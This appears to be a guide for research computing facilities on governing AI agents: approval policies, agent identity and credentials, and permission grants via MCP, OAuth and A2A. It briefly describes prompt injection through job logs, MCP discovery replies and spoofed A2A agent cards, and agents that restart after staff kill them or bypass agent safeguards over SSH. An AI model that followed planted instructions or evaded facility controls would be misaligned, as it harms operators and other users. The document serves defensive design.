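*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) likewise concludes that automatic approval in a sandbox is only as good as the sandbox's configuration. A tested sandbox is still the better control for reading and editing files, where approval requests are most frequent. Approval is more useful for a few consequential actions, such as submitting jobs, deleting data and changing permissions. People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. In Anthropic's usage data, they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. They had evidently read the plans they rejected, though their reasons may have been unrelated to safety.

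### An agent left overnight

Suppose the chemist's simulation fails at six in the evening. Before going home, the chemist tells an agent to read the log, correct the job script and resubmit the job. Here is how each facility's guidance would apply.

| Facility | May the agent do this? | Deciding rule |
|---|---|---|
| University of Arizona | No, not even the diagnosis | Unattended control of commands and files is prohibited |
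| NERSC | Diagnosis and editing, but it should stop before resubmitting | Recommended settings require approval to leave the sandbox |
| Purdue RCAC | Diagnosis and a draft script, but no resubmission | Agents should not submit jobs unattended |
| FASRC | Not unless someone is watching | Users must monitor sessions actively |
| CHTC | No | Agents may not run unattended for long periods |
| Aalto Scientific Computing | Advised against | Users should stay present, and agents should ask before submitting |
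| NSF NCAR | No, it must wait at the first command | The user approves each command |
| ALCF | Apparently yes | No published rule against it |

NERSC doesn't expressly prohibit agents from submitting jobs unattended, but its recommended sandbox blocks network access by default. An agent needs the network to reach the scheduler, so it should stop and ask for approval before submitting. NERSC also suggests a container for running agents without approval requests, but that container has no network access, so an agent couldn't submit jobs from there either.

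At NERSC and Purdue, the chemist could come back to a diagnosis and a corrected script, check both and submit the job at eight in the morning, losing one night of computing. A facility could avoid the delay by letting the user approve one resubmission in advance, limited to the original job's resources. For the chemist's job, the most the agent could waste is 20 node-hours. None of the eight facilities offers this in its agent guidance, and it would work only if the scheduler or an API enforced the limit.

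### Clauses for a usable policy

A short policy can cover the main decisions. The wording below is a starting point for a facility that allows some unattended work.

| Clause | Example wording |
|---|---|
| Accountable person | Each agent has one named user, who answers for everything it does, including its jobs and sub-agents. |
| Permitted autonomy | An agent may read and edit files in its task directory without approval. A person must approve job submissions, deletions and permission changes, except for one resubmission within limits agreed in advance. |
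| Credentials | Do not put passwords, private keys or tokens in prompts, or give them to an agent on a computer you do not control. After a failed login, the agent must stop and tell you. |
| Location | Agents may run on the nodes listed here or on your own computer. Heavy work must go through the scheduler. |
| Termination | Staff may stop an agent immediately if it threatens the service, data or other users. They will then tell you why. |

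The clause naming an accountable person is the least controversial, since every facility in the table except ALCF explicitly holds users responsible for their agents. Responsibility is less clear when something the facility supplied causes a mistake. Ross worries that users will trust a tool because staff provided it, and leaves open where responsibility ends. A policy should at least tell users to check what such tools produce. Arizona also expects users to help investigate incidents, which is worth copying because staff may not know what the user asked the agent to do.

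The autonomy clause should describe actions rather than name software settings, because a vendor can change what a setting does or which one is the default. The facility's data classification rules apply whatever level of autonomy it chooses.

MIT CSAIL has a practical method for handling credentials. The user opens an SSH connection and answers the second login check by phone, and the agent then works through the open connection. The instruction to stop after a failed login matters because repeated failures at MIT block the computer's network address, which also locks out colleagues who share it. The first block lasts two minutes, and each further block lasts twice as long as the one before.

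Choosing where agents run involves a trade-off. TACC, the Texas supercomputing centre, requires all AI-assisted work to run on compute nodes, while MIT CSAIL prefers agents to run on laptops. Both policies keep the load off login nodes. However, NERSC warns that an agent sending its own SSH commands from elsewhere appears to be the user and bypasses the safeguards NERSC has installed for agents. A facility that has agents run on laptops will therefore need limits that apply to the whole account.

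The grounds for termination should be specific enough that users know what to avoid. TACC's *User Services Frequently Asked Questions* lists "improper use of AI tools" among the reasons for losing access to the job queue, and says staff usually have no time to warn the user first. Arizona may stop anything that behaves like an autonomous agent, even if the user's intention is unclear, and contacts the user afterwards when practical. An ordinary workflow program that resubmits failed jobs could easily look like an agent. Staff should be able to stop a harmful process at once, but they should hear from the user before suspending the account.

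## Registering an agent and verifying its identity

When agents share their users' accounts, staff can't tell which requests came from an agent, so it is hard to apply a rule that every agent must have an accountable person. Registration solves part of this problem. The facility records what each agent is and who is accountable for it, then issues a credential, such as a key or certificate, that the agent presents when it connects.

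### What a credential can identify

"The agent" can mean a language model, the software around it, or the session in which they run. When the chemist's agent submits a repaired job, the software, such as Claude Code, passes the job log to the model, the model chooses a command, and the software runs it. The session began when the chemist asked for the repair. The chemist, who started the agent and set its task, is the operator.

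Many of the credentials below rely on a pair of keys. The agent's software signs a message with a private key, and the service checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves only that the signer could use the private key. Anything else the facility concludes depends on what staff checked at registration and how well the owner has protected the key since then.

| What to identify | What the facility can verify | What it has to take on trust |
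|---|---|---|
| Operator | A person passed a university login and registered the key | That person is still the one directing the agent |
| Surrounding software | Which program started, if the facility manages the machine | Its settings and add-ons, and on a user's laptop the program itself |
| Session | Requests come from the holder of a key issued for that session | The session is still doing the original task |
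| Model | Which model files loaded, if the facility runs the model | The model's name and version, if a company runs it |

The model is usually the hardest part of an agent's identity to verify. Most coding agents send text to a model in a company's data centre, while the key stays with the software on the user's side. If the chemist switches models mid-session, the software can still sign the next request with the same key.

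*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, South's October 2025 paper for the OpenID Foundation, a login standards body, recommends adding the model, its version and its capabilities to an agent's identity. Services could then adjust the agent's access according to risk, and the details would help staff find every agent that uses a model with a newly discovered weakness. But when the model runs elsewhere, these details are usually unverified reports from the user or the software.

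An agent's key doesn't prove what the agent intends, because an agent hijacked by planted text still signs its requests with the same key. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, written for NIST, the US standards institute, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public, among other open questions, "How might an agent convey the intent of its actions?" An agent could attach a statement of purpose to each request, but the model would write that statement, so the planted text could change it too.

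### Four ways for an agent to log in

| Option | How the facility issues it | What the log shows | What a thief gains | How staff revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own login | The user logs in and starts the agent | The user | Everything the user can reach, until the login expires | Block the user, who also loses access |
| Shared service account | An administrator creates an account and hands out its password or key | The service | Everything the service can do, until someone changes the secret | Change the secret, which interrupts every agent using it |
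| Robot certificate or client credential | Staff check a named owner, then register the agent's key or secret | The agent, and through it the owner | The agent's permissions, until expiry or revocation | Revoke that credential; the owner can still log in |
| Separate agent identity linked to a user | The user registers the agent, which gets a short-lived credential for each session | The agent, the session and the user | One session's permissions, often for an hour or less | Disable the session, the agent or the user |

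Most agents use the user's own login because it takes no extra work. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, Fisher and Galluzzo object that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to show who took an action so that they can't plausibly deny it. A facility that holds users responsible for their agents may not need to know whether the user or the agent acted to assign blame, but it does need to know this to investigate, because a stolen password and a poisoned log file call for different responses.

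A shared service account suits a program with one fixed job, such as a nightly data transfer. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* contrasts such programs with agents. If five researchers direct agents through one account, staff can't tell from the account name whose agent deleted a file. The account's credentials are also easily exposed. NIST warns that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, which agents read.

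A client credential lets an agent log in under its own name. The owner registers the agent with the login service, which issues an identifier and a secret or accepts a public key. The agent then uses these to obtain access tokens. The credential's value depends on the registration step. MCP has used dynamic client registration, which lets any program register itself. South warns that open registration produces anonymous clients with no link to an accountable party, and that an attacker could flood the service with registrations.

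Under one proposed replacement, the client publishes a description of itself at a web address, and the server fetches and checks that description. This check could show that a request involves a particular company's coding tool, but it would not identify the chemist's copy. A facility should therefore register a client only after the accountable person has logged in.

### The precedent of robot certificates

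Grid computing, which pools machines at many institutions, has had written rules for unattended programs since at least 2010. A robot certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named automated program. EUGridPMA, the body that sets certificate rules for European grids, requires the name to identify both the robot's function and the individual responsible for it. Staff can therefore use a log entry to find someone to call.

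EUGridPMA's *Guideline on Approved Robots* (2010) sets rules for key storage that are much stricter than current practice with agents. If the key is in a file, it must be on a secured and monitored computer in a locked room, where only the people responsible for the robot have access. Neither a login node with hundreds of users nor the chemist's laptop could qualify. However, the guideline allows a secure key store to supply short-lived credentials to less secure machines. An agent on a login node could likewise use a credential that expires after an hour, while its long-lived key stays elsewhere.

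*TCS Model Process Non-SAML Personal Issuance*, from GÉANT, the organisation that connects Europe's research networks, describes how to issue a certificate. An administrator takes the applicant's name and email address from the institution's staff or identity records and adds a unique identifier. The applicant then receives an email invitation and generates the certificate in a browser. The process forbids automatic renewal because that would bypass the identity check. Under DutchGrid rules, a holder whose key may have been stolen must promptly ask the issuer to revoke the certificate, which is possible only if the holder notices the theft.

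Certificates can also carry separate labels for different kinds of assurance. EUGridPMA's *IGTF One Statement Certificate Policies* defines one set of labels for the type of holder (person, robot or computer), another for how the issuer checked the holder's identity, and a third for how the holder protects the key. A facility could use similar labels for agents and, for example, refuse to let an agent delete data if its key is stored in an ordinary file.

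Robot certificates are still in use. According to the Dutch particle physics institute Nikhef (2023), one GÉANT certificate type covers software that acts on behalf of a person or group. Minutes from EUGridPMA (2025) recommend robot certificates for almost all automated clients. This recommendation is timely because many research services have relied on website certificates that also work for client logins, and Google is using its Chrome browser to force issuers to stop selling them.

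The precedent fits AI agents less well in one respect. A robot has a fixed function, so staff can tell from its name what it should be doing. Registering an AI agent as "simulation repair" doesn't restrict it to that task, because it can write and run almost any program.

A web portal that serves many users needs to show which user is behind each request. EGI, a European federation of computing centres, does this with a *per-user sub-proxy*. The portal uses its robot certificate to create a temporary certificate that also identifies the user. One EGI sample names a training service and the user "test1", and lasts about 24 hours. Staff can suspend the robot if someone may have stolen its key, or suspend one user and leave the portal running.

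This is close to a separate agent identity linked to a user, but it has two weaknesses. Each temporary certificate can inherit all the robot's roles, so the robot may request only roles for which all its users are eligible. The portal also writes the user's name itself, so anyone who stole the robot's key could forge requests in any user's name. A facility can avoid this by having its own login service check both the user and the agent before it issues a token that names both.

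### Proving that the agent holds the key

Proof of possession removes the main weakness of bearer tokens by tying each token to a private key. The agent must prove that it holds the key each time it uses the token.

When an agent connects, mutual TLS checks that it holds the private key for its certificate. TLS encrypts connections to secure websites, and normally only the website presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the agent also presents one and signs part of the connection set-up with its private key. The login service puts a fingerprint of the agent's certificate in the access token, and the API accepts the token only from a client that connects with the same certificate.

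With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the agent's software instead attaches a short signed message to each request, containing the web address, the type of request, the time and a number it uses only once. Someone who has stolen only the token can't sign a new message. DPoP is useful when the encrypted connection ends at a gateway before the request reaches the API. However, the signature doesn't cover the body of the request, so it doesn't authenticate the job script inside.

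Both methods leave the question of how the agent gets its key in the first place. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard for giving names and short-lived certificates to running programs, and SPIRE is software that issues them. Here is how the chemist's agent could log in from a machine that the facility manages:

1. Staff register a name for the agent, such as `spiffe://cluster.example/agents/repair-0417`. They specify the machines, system account and program file that it may use.
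2. When the machine starts, the SPIRE software on it proves to a central server which machine it is.
3. The chemist starts the agent, which asks SPIRE for an identity. It doesn't need a password. SPIRE asks the operating system which program is calling, then compares the program and its account with the registration.
4. If they match, SPIRE gives the agent a private key and a certificate, typically valid for an hour. It replaces both before they expire.
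5. The agent connects to the facility's login service over mutual TLS. The service looks up the agent and its accountable person, then issues a token that contains the certificate's fingerprint.
6. The agent sends the token to the facility API over mutual TLS. The API compares the fingerprints, then checks whether the token permits the request.

If the token turns up in a job log, another user can't use it. An attacker who takes over the agent's account is harder to stop, because they may be able to read the key from memory or give the agent new instructions. Long tasks also take slightly more work, because each new certificate has a new fingerprint, so an agent that works overnight has to request a new token about once an hour.

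South points out that SPIFFE depends on control of the machine, so it would not work this way on the chemist's laptop. Instead, the agent's software could generate a key and the chemist could approve it in a browser after a university login, much as BriCS users approve their SSH certificates. The facility would then know who approved the key, but not which program was using it.

### What attestation adds

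Attestation is evidence about a program or machine that comes from something other than the program itself. SPIRE's check of the account and program file is software attestation. The check relies on the operating system, so an attacker with root access could defeat it.

Identifying an agent by the program file that the operating system reports can fail to distinguish it from other programs. If the agent is written in Python, that file is usually the Python interpreter, which any other Python script would match. A fingerprint of the agent's whole container is better because it covers the agent's code and libraries, but it doesn't cover files that the agent opens later, such as a project's instructions. Coding agents also update often, and each update changes the fingerprint, so someone has to approve new versions or the agents can't log in.

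Hardware attestation relies on a security chip or the processor instead. A chip can record fingerprints of the software that loads as a machine starts and sign them with a key that never leaves the chip. Some processors can also isolate a program's memory from the machine's administrators and sign a fingerprint of what the program loaded. These methods can reveal that a machine has been tampered with and make keys much harder to copy.

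If the facility runs an open-weight model, it could include the model's files in the fingerprint to verify which model the agent uses. If the model runs in a company's data centre, the company would have to supply the evidence. Even complete evidence wouldn't rule out hijacking, since an agent whose model, software and machine are all approved can still follow a malicious instruction in a job log. Hardware attestation is therefore easiest to justify for agents that handle sensitive data or hold long-lived keys.

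### Current guidance

NIST's February 2026 concept paper consists mostly of questions. Booth and colleagues ask what information an agent's identity needs, whether it should last beyond one task, and whether it should depend on particular hardware. They are considering existing standards, including OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE, rather than a new one. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper received more than 600 formal responses.

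The proposed project covers organisations that control their agents and excludes external agents from untrusted sources. Research facilities fall between these two cases. They know their users, but many users work for other institutions and run agents on laptops unknown to the facility.

NIST took a clearer position in an August post, which said that each agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates it, and that short-lived agents should have short-lived credentials. The post names OAuth and SPIFFE as standards that organisations can use now. Booth and three colleagues followed with a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), on 27 October. Both posts are advice and don't oblige a facility to change its login system.

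South finds that existing standards work well for an agent that uses several tools within one organisation, but leave large gaps when agents cross between organisations. South describes four models. The first adds details such as the model and version to a service account, and South expects companies to adopt it first. The second derives the agent's identity from a user's session. In the third, organisations accept one another's agents through a federation, and in the fourth, each agent manages its own keys and identifier.

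Federation would suit research best in the long run, because universities already verify people for outside facilities. But a university would first have to register its researchers' agents, and a facility would have to trust that it had done so carefully. Commercial products won't meet this need soon. Microsoft and Okta have started to offer identity systems for agents, but South reports that different vendors' systems work together only to a limited extent. The OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST in March that people and agents expect identity systems to give more detailed results than they yet can.

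*Globus Auth* (Liming, 2026) announced that the Globus login service now supports non-human agents, and that AI applications already use it to reach data and computing at US national facilities. The announcement doesn't explain how an agent gets its identity or what appears in the logs. Even before this support was added, Globus Auth let an application log in with its own identifier and secret, so a facility that uses the service can register agents as clients without waiting for a new standard.

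### Separate identities or ordinary accounts

If an agent has its own identity, staff can disable it without blocking the chemist. This is useful when an agent keeps restarting after staff kill it, as some did at Isambard. Staff can also give the agent fewer permissions than the chemist has and search the logs for everything it did.

The case for ordinary accounts is that file permissions, quotas and project end dates apply to an agent as soon as it runs under its user's account. A separate agent registry could miss some of these controls, and might leave an agent active after its owner has graduated. It also adds to the already large burden of managing machine identities. Infosys cites a 2025 survey in which machine identities outnumbered human ones by more than 80 to 1.

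Registration is also easy to avoid, because a user who can open a command line can run an unregistered agent there. Anyone who wants to misuse the machine has a reason to do so. Separate identities will therefore mostly cover the agents of cooperative users. They are still worthwhile, because honest errors and hijackings happen to cooperative users too.

In *Agentic AI demands unified approach to human and non-human identity*, Hubbard (2026) argues for governing agents alongside people. South describes a way to do this with SCIM, a standard that many organisations use to create and remove staff accounts. A draft extension would give each agent a record listing its owner and group memberships. When the chemist leaves the project, the process that removes the chemist's account could also remove the agent.

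A simpler option for clusters is a second system account for each person's agents, which BriCS could add alongside that person's existing project accounts. The chemist would share only the task's folder with that account, and existing file permissions and job limits would restrict which files the agents could access and what jobs they could run. Staff could tell the chemist apart from the agents, but not one of the chemist's agents from another.

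This would be enough for coding agents that work while their users are present. Agents that run unattended or call a facility API justify full registration and short-lived credentials, because something may go wrong when nobody is watching.

### A sample registration record

The last column matters most in this record because, without it, staff could easily trust the stated model name as much as the chemist's verified identity.

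| Field | Example | How the facility knows |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | repair-0417 | The facility assigned it |
| Accountable person | The chemist's lasting identifier | University login |
| Project | Water simulations | Project membership list |
| Purpose | Diagnose and repair failed simulations | The chemist stated it |
| Software | Coding agent, approved container version | Attestation on facility machines; the chemist's word elsewhere |
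| Model and provider | Model name, version and company | The chemist or the software reported it |
| Location | The facility's agent nodes | SPIRE checks the machine |
| Credential | One-hour certificates, with keys held in memory | The facility issues them |
| Urgent contact | The chemist's phone number and a deputy | Staff tested both at registration |
| Expiry | 90 days, or the end of the project if sooner | The facility set it |

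The chemist may start the agent described in the record many times, so each session should also have its own identifier in the logs. Staff can then tell Monday's repair from Tuesday's. The record doesn't list permissions, because those should depend on the task.

South recommends deleting a retired agent's identity from every connected system, because revoking only its current credentials would leave an identity that someone could reactivate. A research facility should remove all of the agent's access but keep a closed copy of its record and never reuse its identifier. Otherwise, staff who find damaged data six months later could see repair-0417 in the log but be unable to find out whose agent it was.

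## Negotiating what the agent may do

The registration record for repair-0417 identifies the agent but gives it no permissions. The agent and the facility settle those through capability negotiation. The service lists what it offers, the agent requests what it needs, and the two agree on what the agent may use. The result is a grant, a record of the actions, resources, limits and expiry for one agent and one task.

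### Two meanings of "capability"

In a software protocol, a capability is usually a feature that a program supports, such as sending progress updates during a long job. In access control, it is a permission to act, such as permission to spend the water project's node-hours. Either can exist without the other. For example, a job service that supports 64-node jobs will still reject one if the project has no node-hours left.

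Supported features and permissions are easy to confuse because agents and services exchange lists labelled "capabilities" when they connect. In MCP, a server's list might contain only `tools` and `resources`, which means that it has functions to call and data to read. Even if one of those functions is `submit_job`, the agent may not have permission to call it.

### How MCP settles versions and features

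The current version of MCP came out on 28 July 2026. In *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026) plan the next one for 30 March 2027.

In the 2025 versions of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the client (the part of the agent's software that communicates over MCP) opened each connection with a handshake in which both sides listed their features. The server could store this information for the rest of the session. MCP's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of both the handshake and the session. Every request now carries the client's MCP version and features, so any copy of the server can answer it.

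If the server doesn't support the version the client requests, it returns an error listing the versions it does support, and the client tries again with one they share. A client can also call `server/discover` first. The reply lists the server's versions and features, and sometimes includes written instructions for the model.

Some features of the Model Context Protocol are optional extensions. One of them, Tasks, lets a client check on long-running work, such as a job that waits hours in a queue. If only one side supports an extension, that side must either work without it or reject the request, according to the protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026).

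The discovery exchange does not prove either side's identity. The server reports its own name, and Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) tells clients not to rely on that name for security decisions. The client also supplies its own name, so a facility should identify an agent by its credential. Clients should also be wary of the instructions in the discovery reply, because a malicious server could use them for prompt injection.

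### How an agent gets permission through MCP

MCP handles permissions separately, using OAuth. Suppose the chemist's agent wants to read a job log through the facility's remote MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out this sequence:

1. The agent calls the tool without an access token. The server refuses with error 401 and gives the address of a document about itself. It should also name the scope the agent needs, such as `jobs:read`.
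2. The client fetches the document, which names the authorization server, the login service that issues tokens for this MCP server.
3. The client looks up how that login service works and identifies itself. It can use an identifier that staff registered in advance, or the address of a web page that describes the client.
4. The client opens the chemist's browser. The chemist logs in and approves the scope. The request names the MCP server that will receive the token.
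5. The login service returns a one-time code. If the reply names its sender, the client checks that this is the login service it chose, then exchanges the code for a token.
6. The client repeats the call with the token. The server checks that the token names it as the audience, then returns the log.

The agent finds the error and tries to submit a corrected job. Its token only allows reading, so the server rejects the request with a 403 error that names the missing scope, `jobs:submit`. The client requests a new token with both scopes, the chemist approves again, and the agent retries. MCP calls this step-up authorization.

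If the server's first refusal doesn't name a scope, the client by default requests every scope in the server's published list. If a facility put `data:delete` on that list, agents would then request it at their first login, even if they only needed to read a log. The published list should therefore contain only the scopes that basic use requires.

The sequence took shape over several versions. The June 2025 version added the document that points to the login service, and required clients to name the server that a token is for, so that a malicious server couldn't collect tokens that work elsewhere (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The November version let servers request extra scopes when needed (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The July 2026 version added the check on who sent the one-time code. It also made clients keep a separate credential for each login service, and began to phase out the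 open registration that produced anonymous clients. Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up.

Even the current rules have large gaps for a research facility. Authorization is optional in MCP. Under those rules, local servers, which run on the same machine as the agent, should skip the authorization sequence and use whatever credentials are on that machine, such as the chemist's SSH key.

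The sequence also assumes that someone is at the browser. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) acknowledge in *The New MCP Roadmap* that more and more callers are agents with their own identities, working for a user who isn't present. A standard way to recognise such agents and let them pass narrower authority to sub-agents is still only planned.

### Agent cards and what makes them trustworthy

The chemist's agent may also deal with another agent, such as one that a facility runs to prepare jobs. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for this. Each agent publishes an agent card, a short file that lists its address, login methods and skills.

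Agent cards have the same ambiguity as MCP. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* uses "capabilities" to mean features such as streaming, and describes a skill as "largely a descriptive concept", something the agent is likely to do well. Listing "submit simulations" as a skill on a card therefore does not give anyone permission to submit them.

Cards are also easy to fake. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes an attack in which someone copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that clients send their work to the attacker. In another, the attacker hides instructions in the card's descriptions, where the client's model reads them.

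A card can carry a digital signature, which reveals any change made after signing. The signature is optional, though, and an impostor can sign a false card with their own key. The facility therefore needs its own list of trusted organisations and their keys, instead of accepting whatever key the card points to.

A valid signature from a trusted laboratory does not prove that the card is accurate. The laboratory may have overstated what its agent can do, or changed the model since it wrote the card. Only testing can show whether the card is accurate, so it would be more useful if it linked to results that others could reproduce.

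The Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme that applies AI to science, may have the largest collection of such descriptions in research computing. Corley (2026), in *ModCon and AmSC Interconnections*, reports more than 350 model and agent cards covering over 30 topics. The cards record what each model or agent can do, its constraints and its intended use. A tool also uses them to assemble workflows from the department's models and agents in response to plain-language requests.

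In May 2026, the software could extract the information for a card but did not yet send it to the platform's catalogue. Granting permissions was even less automated. Researchers still needed a separate account at each facility, and staff approved Globus identities by hand, a step Corley wanted to automate before more than 100 teams arrived. An agent could therefore find a suitable model on the platform well before anyone had given the agent access to a machine to run it on.

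### Why scopes are too coarse

A scope such as `jobs:submit` covers both a 10-minute test on one node and a 12-hour run on 64 nodes. It doesn't specify a project, a directory or a budget. A facility could create scopes such as `jobs:submit:water:8nodes:6hours`, but it would soon have thousands of them, and every service would need to interpret the names the same way.

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell point out in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396) that a scope can express "read my profile" but not "transfer 45 euros to this merchant" or "read directory A and write file X". Their internet standard addresses this by adding a field called `authorization_details`, which holds a list of structured permissions. Each entry has a type that determines which other fields it may contain.

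The standard supplies a few common fields, such as actions and locations, but none for nodes or node-hours. A facility would define one type for batch jobs, with fields for the project, the number of nodes and the running time, and another for files, with a field for the path. The login service must reject any entry with an unknown type or field, which helps because agents sometimes invent plausible options.

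Designers of these types need to be careful about combinations, because every action in an entry applies to every location in that entry. If the agent asks to read and write both the input folder and the repair folder in a single entry, approval would let it overwrite the original inputs. It should use one entry to read the inputs and another to write to the repair folder.

The login service may grant less than the agent requested, and it normally returns the granted details along with the token. The service that receives the token can then enforce the numbers the chemist approved. By default, the request passes through the user's browser, where someone could alter it. The client can prevent this by sending the details straight to the login service and passing only a reference through the browser.

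Another approach is to check the settings of each tool call when the agent makes it. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) proposes a standard way for an MCP server to send those settings to a separate policy service, which must allow the call before the tool runs. The policy service could account for changes since the token was issued, such as a colleague using up most of the project's time. However, the chemist may not have seen or approved the limits it applies. A facility could use both approaches, putting approved limits in the token and checking the project's remaining time at each submission.

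### A request, an offer and a grant

Suppose the failed simulation had instead been a much larger one, run on 64 nodes with a 12-hour limit. The agent copies those figures into its request and asks for write access to the whole project folder.

```json
{
  "agent": "repair-0417",
  "task": "Repair and rerun failed run 12",
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "batch_job", "project": "water",
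      "actions": ["submit", "status", "cancel"],
      "max_nodes": 64, "max_hours": 12, "node_hours": 768 },
    { "type": "files", "path": "/water",
      "actions": ["read", "write"] }
  ]
}
```

The request comes to 768 node-hours, and the project has 500 left. The scheduler would refuse the job anyway, but an agent that learns only that the limit is 500 might then request 62 nodes for eight hours, which would use 496 node-hours and leave the rest of the group with almost nothing.

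The service therefore offers eight nodes for six hours, which comes to 48 node-hours. In this example, the project lead has decided that an agent may use at most a tenth of the remaining balance, or 50 node-hours, on any one task.

```json
{
  "reason": "500 node-hours left; limit per agent task is 50",
  "valid_for_hours": 24,
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "batch_job", "project": "water",
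      "actions": ["submit", "status", "cancel"],
      "max_nodes": 8, "max_hours": 6, "node_hours": 48 },
    { "type": "files", "path": "/water/run12",
      "actions": ["read"] },
    { "type": "files", "path": "/water/run12-repair",
      "actions": ["read", "write"] }
  ]
}
```

This offer is enough to test the repair on a shorter run, but not to finish the simulation. If the simulation needs more memory than eight nodes have, the agent could propose 16 nodes for three hours, which uses the same number of node-hours. In this example, the agent accepts the offer, the chemist approves it, and the facility records the grant.

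```json
{
  "grant": "G-2093",
  "agent": "repair-0417",
  "session": "S-118",
  "accountable_person": "chemist-5521",
  "approved": "2026-12-07T18:10Z",
  "expires": "2026-12-08T18:10Z",
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "batch_job", "project": "water",
      "actions": ["submit", "status", "cancel"],
      "max_nodes": 8, "max_hours": 6, "node_hours": 48 },
    { "type": "files", "path": "/water/run12",
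      "actions": ["read"] },
    { "type": "files", "path": "/water/run12-repair",
      "actions": ["read", "write"] }
  ]
}
```

The 48 node-hours are a total for the task. If the agent runs a one-hour test on eight nodes, it has 40 left. The facility's definition of a batch job should also specify that `cancel` applies only to jobs submitted under this grant, since the chemist may have others running.

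The grant also needs to define what its expiry means for jobs, since a six-hour job that waits 20 hours in the queue would still be running when the grant ends. The facility could let that job finish, because the node-hour limit already limits how much compute the job can use, but accept no new jobs after the expiry. The agent's access token can expire much sooner than the grant, as long as the agent can renew it. The scheduler also needs to check the grant's limits, or they will have little effect.

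Neither MCP nor RFC 9396 defines a counter-offer. A login service can approve less than the agent requested, but there is no standard message for refusing a request and proposing an alternative. A facility would have to build that step itself, perhaps as an MCP tool that takes a proposed request and returns an acceptable one.

### Who approves

The agent should not be able to approve its own request. An agent that controls the chemist's browser could click the approval button while the chemist is logged in, so approval on a separate device, such as a phone, is safer.

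An existing standard called CIBA (Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication) works this way. The agent's software sends a request to the login service, which notifies the chemist's phone, and the agent can continue with other work while it waits. South recommends it for tasks that run for hours or days after the user's first instruction. The notification can include a short message such as "8 nodes, 6 hours, 48 of 500 node-hours", which is much easier for the chemist to judge than a request to submit `run.sh`.

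MCP also lets a server request more information in the middle of a tool call, and the client then sends the call again with the answer. Supabase, a database company quoted by Model Context Protocol (2026), welcomes this as a way to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it. But the answer comes through the agent's own software, so a facility's server can't verify that a person gave it. For important decisions, the server can instead send the user to a web page outside that software.

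Not every request needs the same approver. A facility could divide them like this:

| Request | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Read the failed run's log and input files | Nobody further; the chemist approved this by starting the task |
| Up to a tenth of the remaining node-hours, and one writable directory | The chemist |
| More than a tenth of the remaining node-hours | The project lead |
| Data from another project | The chemist and that project's lead |

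The service should base its offer on the facility's records, such as the balance and the project's membership list, not on the agent's description of its task.

### Research that doesn't fit a task description

A grant works best when someone can say in advance what the task requires, but in research this is often not possible. At an April 2026 event for the Genesis Mission, an agent moved a program from the Frontier supercomputer to another machine, Polaris, and ran a training job there without human intervention, resolving six runtime errors along the way. Nobody could have listed those errors beforehand, or the files and libraries the agent would need to fix them.

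If a grant lists every permitted step, the agent will keep stopping to ask for more permissions. The chemist will probably start approving requests without reading them, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. A grant for exploratory work should mostly limit the damage the agent can do, by setting a fixed budget, a deadline and one location it can write to, and leave the agent free to choose its steps within those limits.

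Read access is harder to set. An agent tracing an unfamiliar error may need to read a lot of code and old results, but each extra file could contain confidential data or text planted by an attacker. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent read all of the project's code and the failed run, and to require a new request for other people's data.

Long projects can also proceed in stages. The chemist's agent could first get read access to diagnose the failure, then the 48 node-hours to test a repair. The full run needs 768 node-hours, so the project lead would have to obtain more time before anyone could start it. That would be a good time for the chemist to check the science.

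### How repeated requests widen access

Small additional requests may each be reasonable, but together they can far exceed what anyone would have approved at the start. Ten grants of 48 node-hours come to 480, nearly everything the project has left. Capping each grant at a tenth of the remaining balance slows this growth, because the cap shrinks with the balance, but doesn't stop it.

Under MCP's step-up process, the scopes a client requests accumulate by default. When a client asks for a new scope, it should also ask for all the scopes it requested before, so that it doesn't lose access partway through a task. An agent that needed `data:delete` once will therefore keep asking for it. MCP recommends limiting retries after failed requests, but this doesn't stop an agent from accumulating scopes through successful ones.

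A2A is stricter here. An agent can pause a task to wait for authorization, but Ghumare notes that pausing the task does not itself grant authorization, and that the agent must not assume a credential it receives during one pause will cover later messages in the same task.

A facility can control accumulation by treating each request as a change to the original grant:

- The approval page shows the new total, such as "96 node-hours for this task, up from 48", as well as the increase.
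- The total for the task counts towards the approval limits, so the second request for 48 node-hours goes to the project lead even though each one is small.
- An extra permission lasts only as long as the step that needs it, and doesn't extend the grant's expiry.
- After a set number of changes, the agent has to stop and the chemist has to restate the task.

The login service needs a way to tell whether a new request is for more access than the old one. RFC 9396 has no general method for this, because the meaning of each field depends on the service. A request for more node-hours is an increase. But eight nodes for six hours and 16 nodes for three hours both use 48 node-hours, so the facility has to decide whether going from the first to the second also counts as an increase. Whoever defines the batch job type should write the comparison rules at the same time.

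### What is available now

A facility can build a system like the one in the example today, but it would have to write several parts itself.

| Part | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| MCP version and feature exchange | Released in July, with support in the four main software kits from the first day; Anthropic began rolling it out in Claude products at the same time |
| MCP authorization and step-up | In the current specification, but optional |
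| MCP standards for agent identity and delegation | Planned |
| Signed A2A cards | In version 1.0, but optional; the Python and JavaScript kits can sign and check them |
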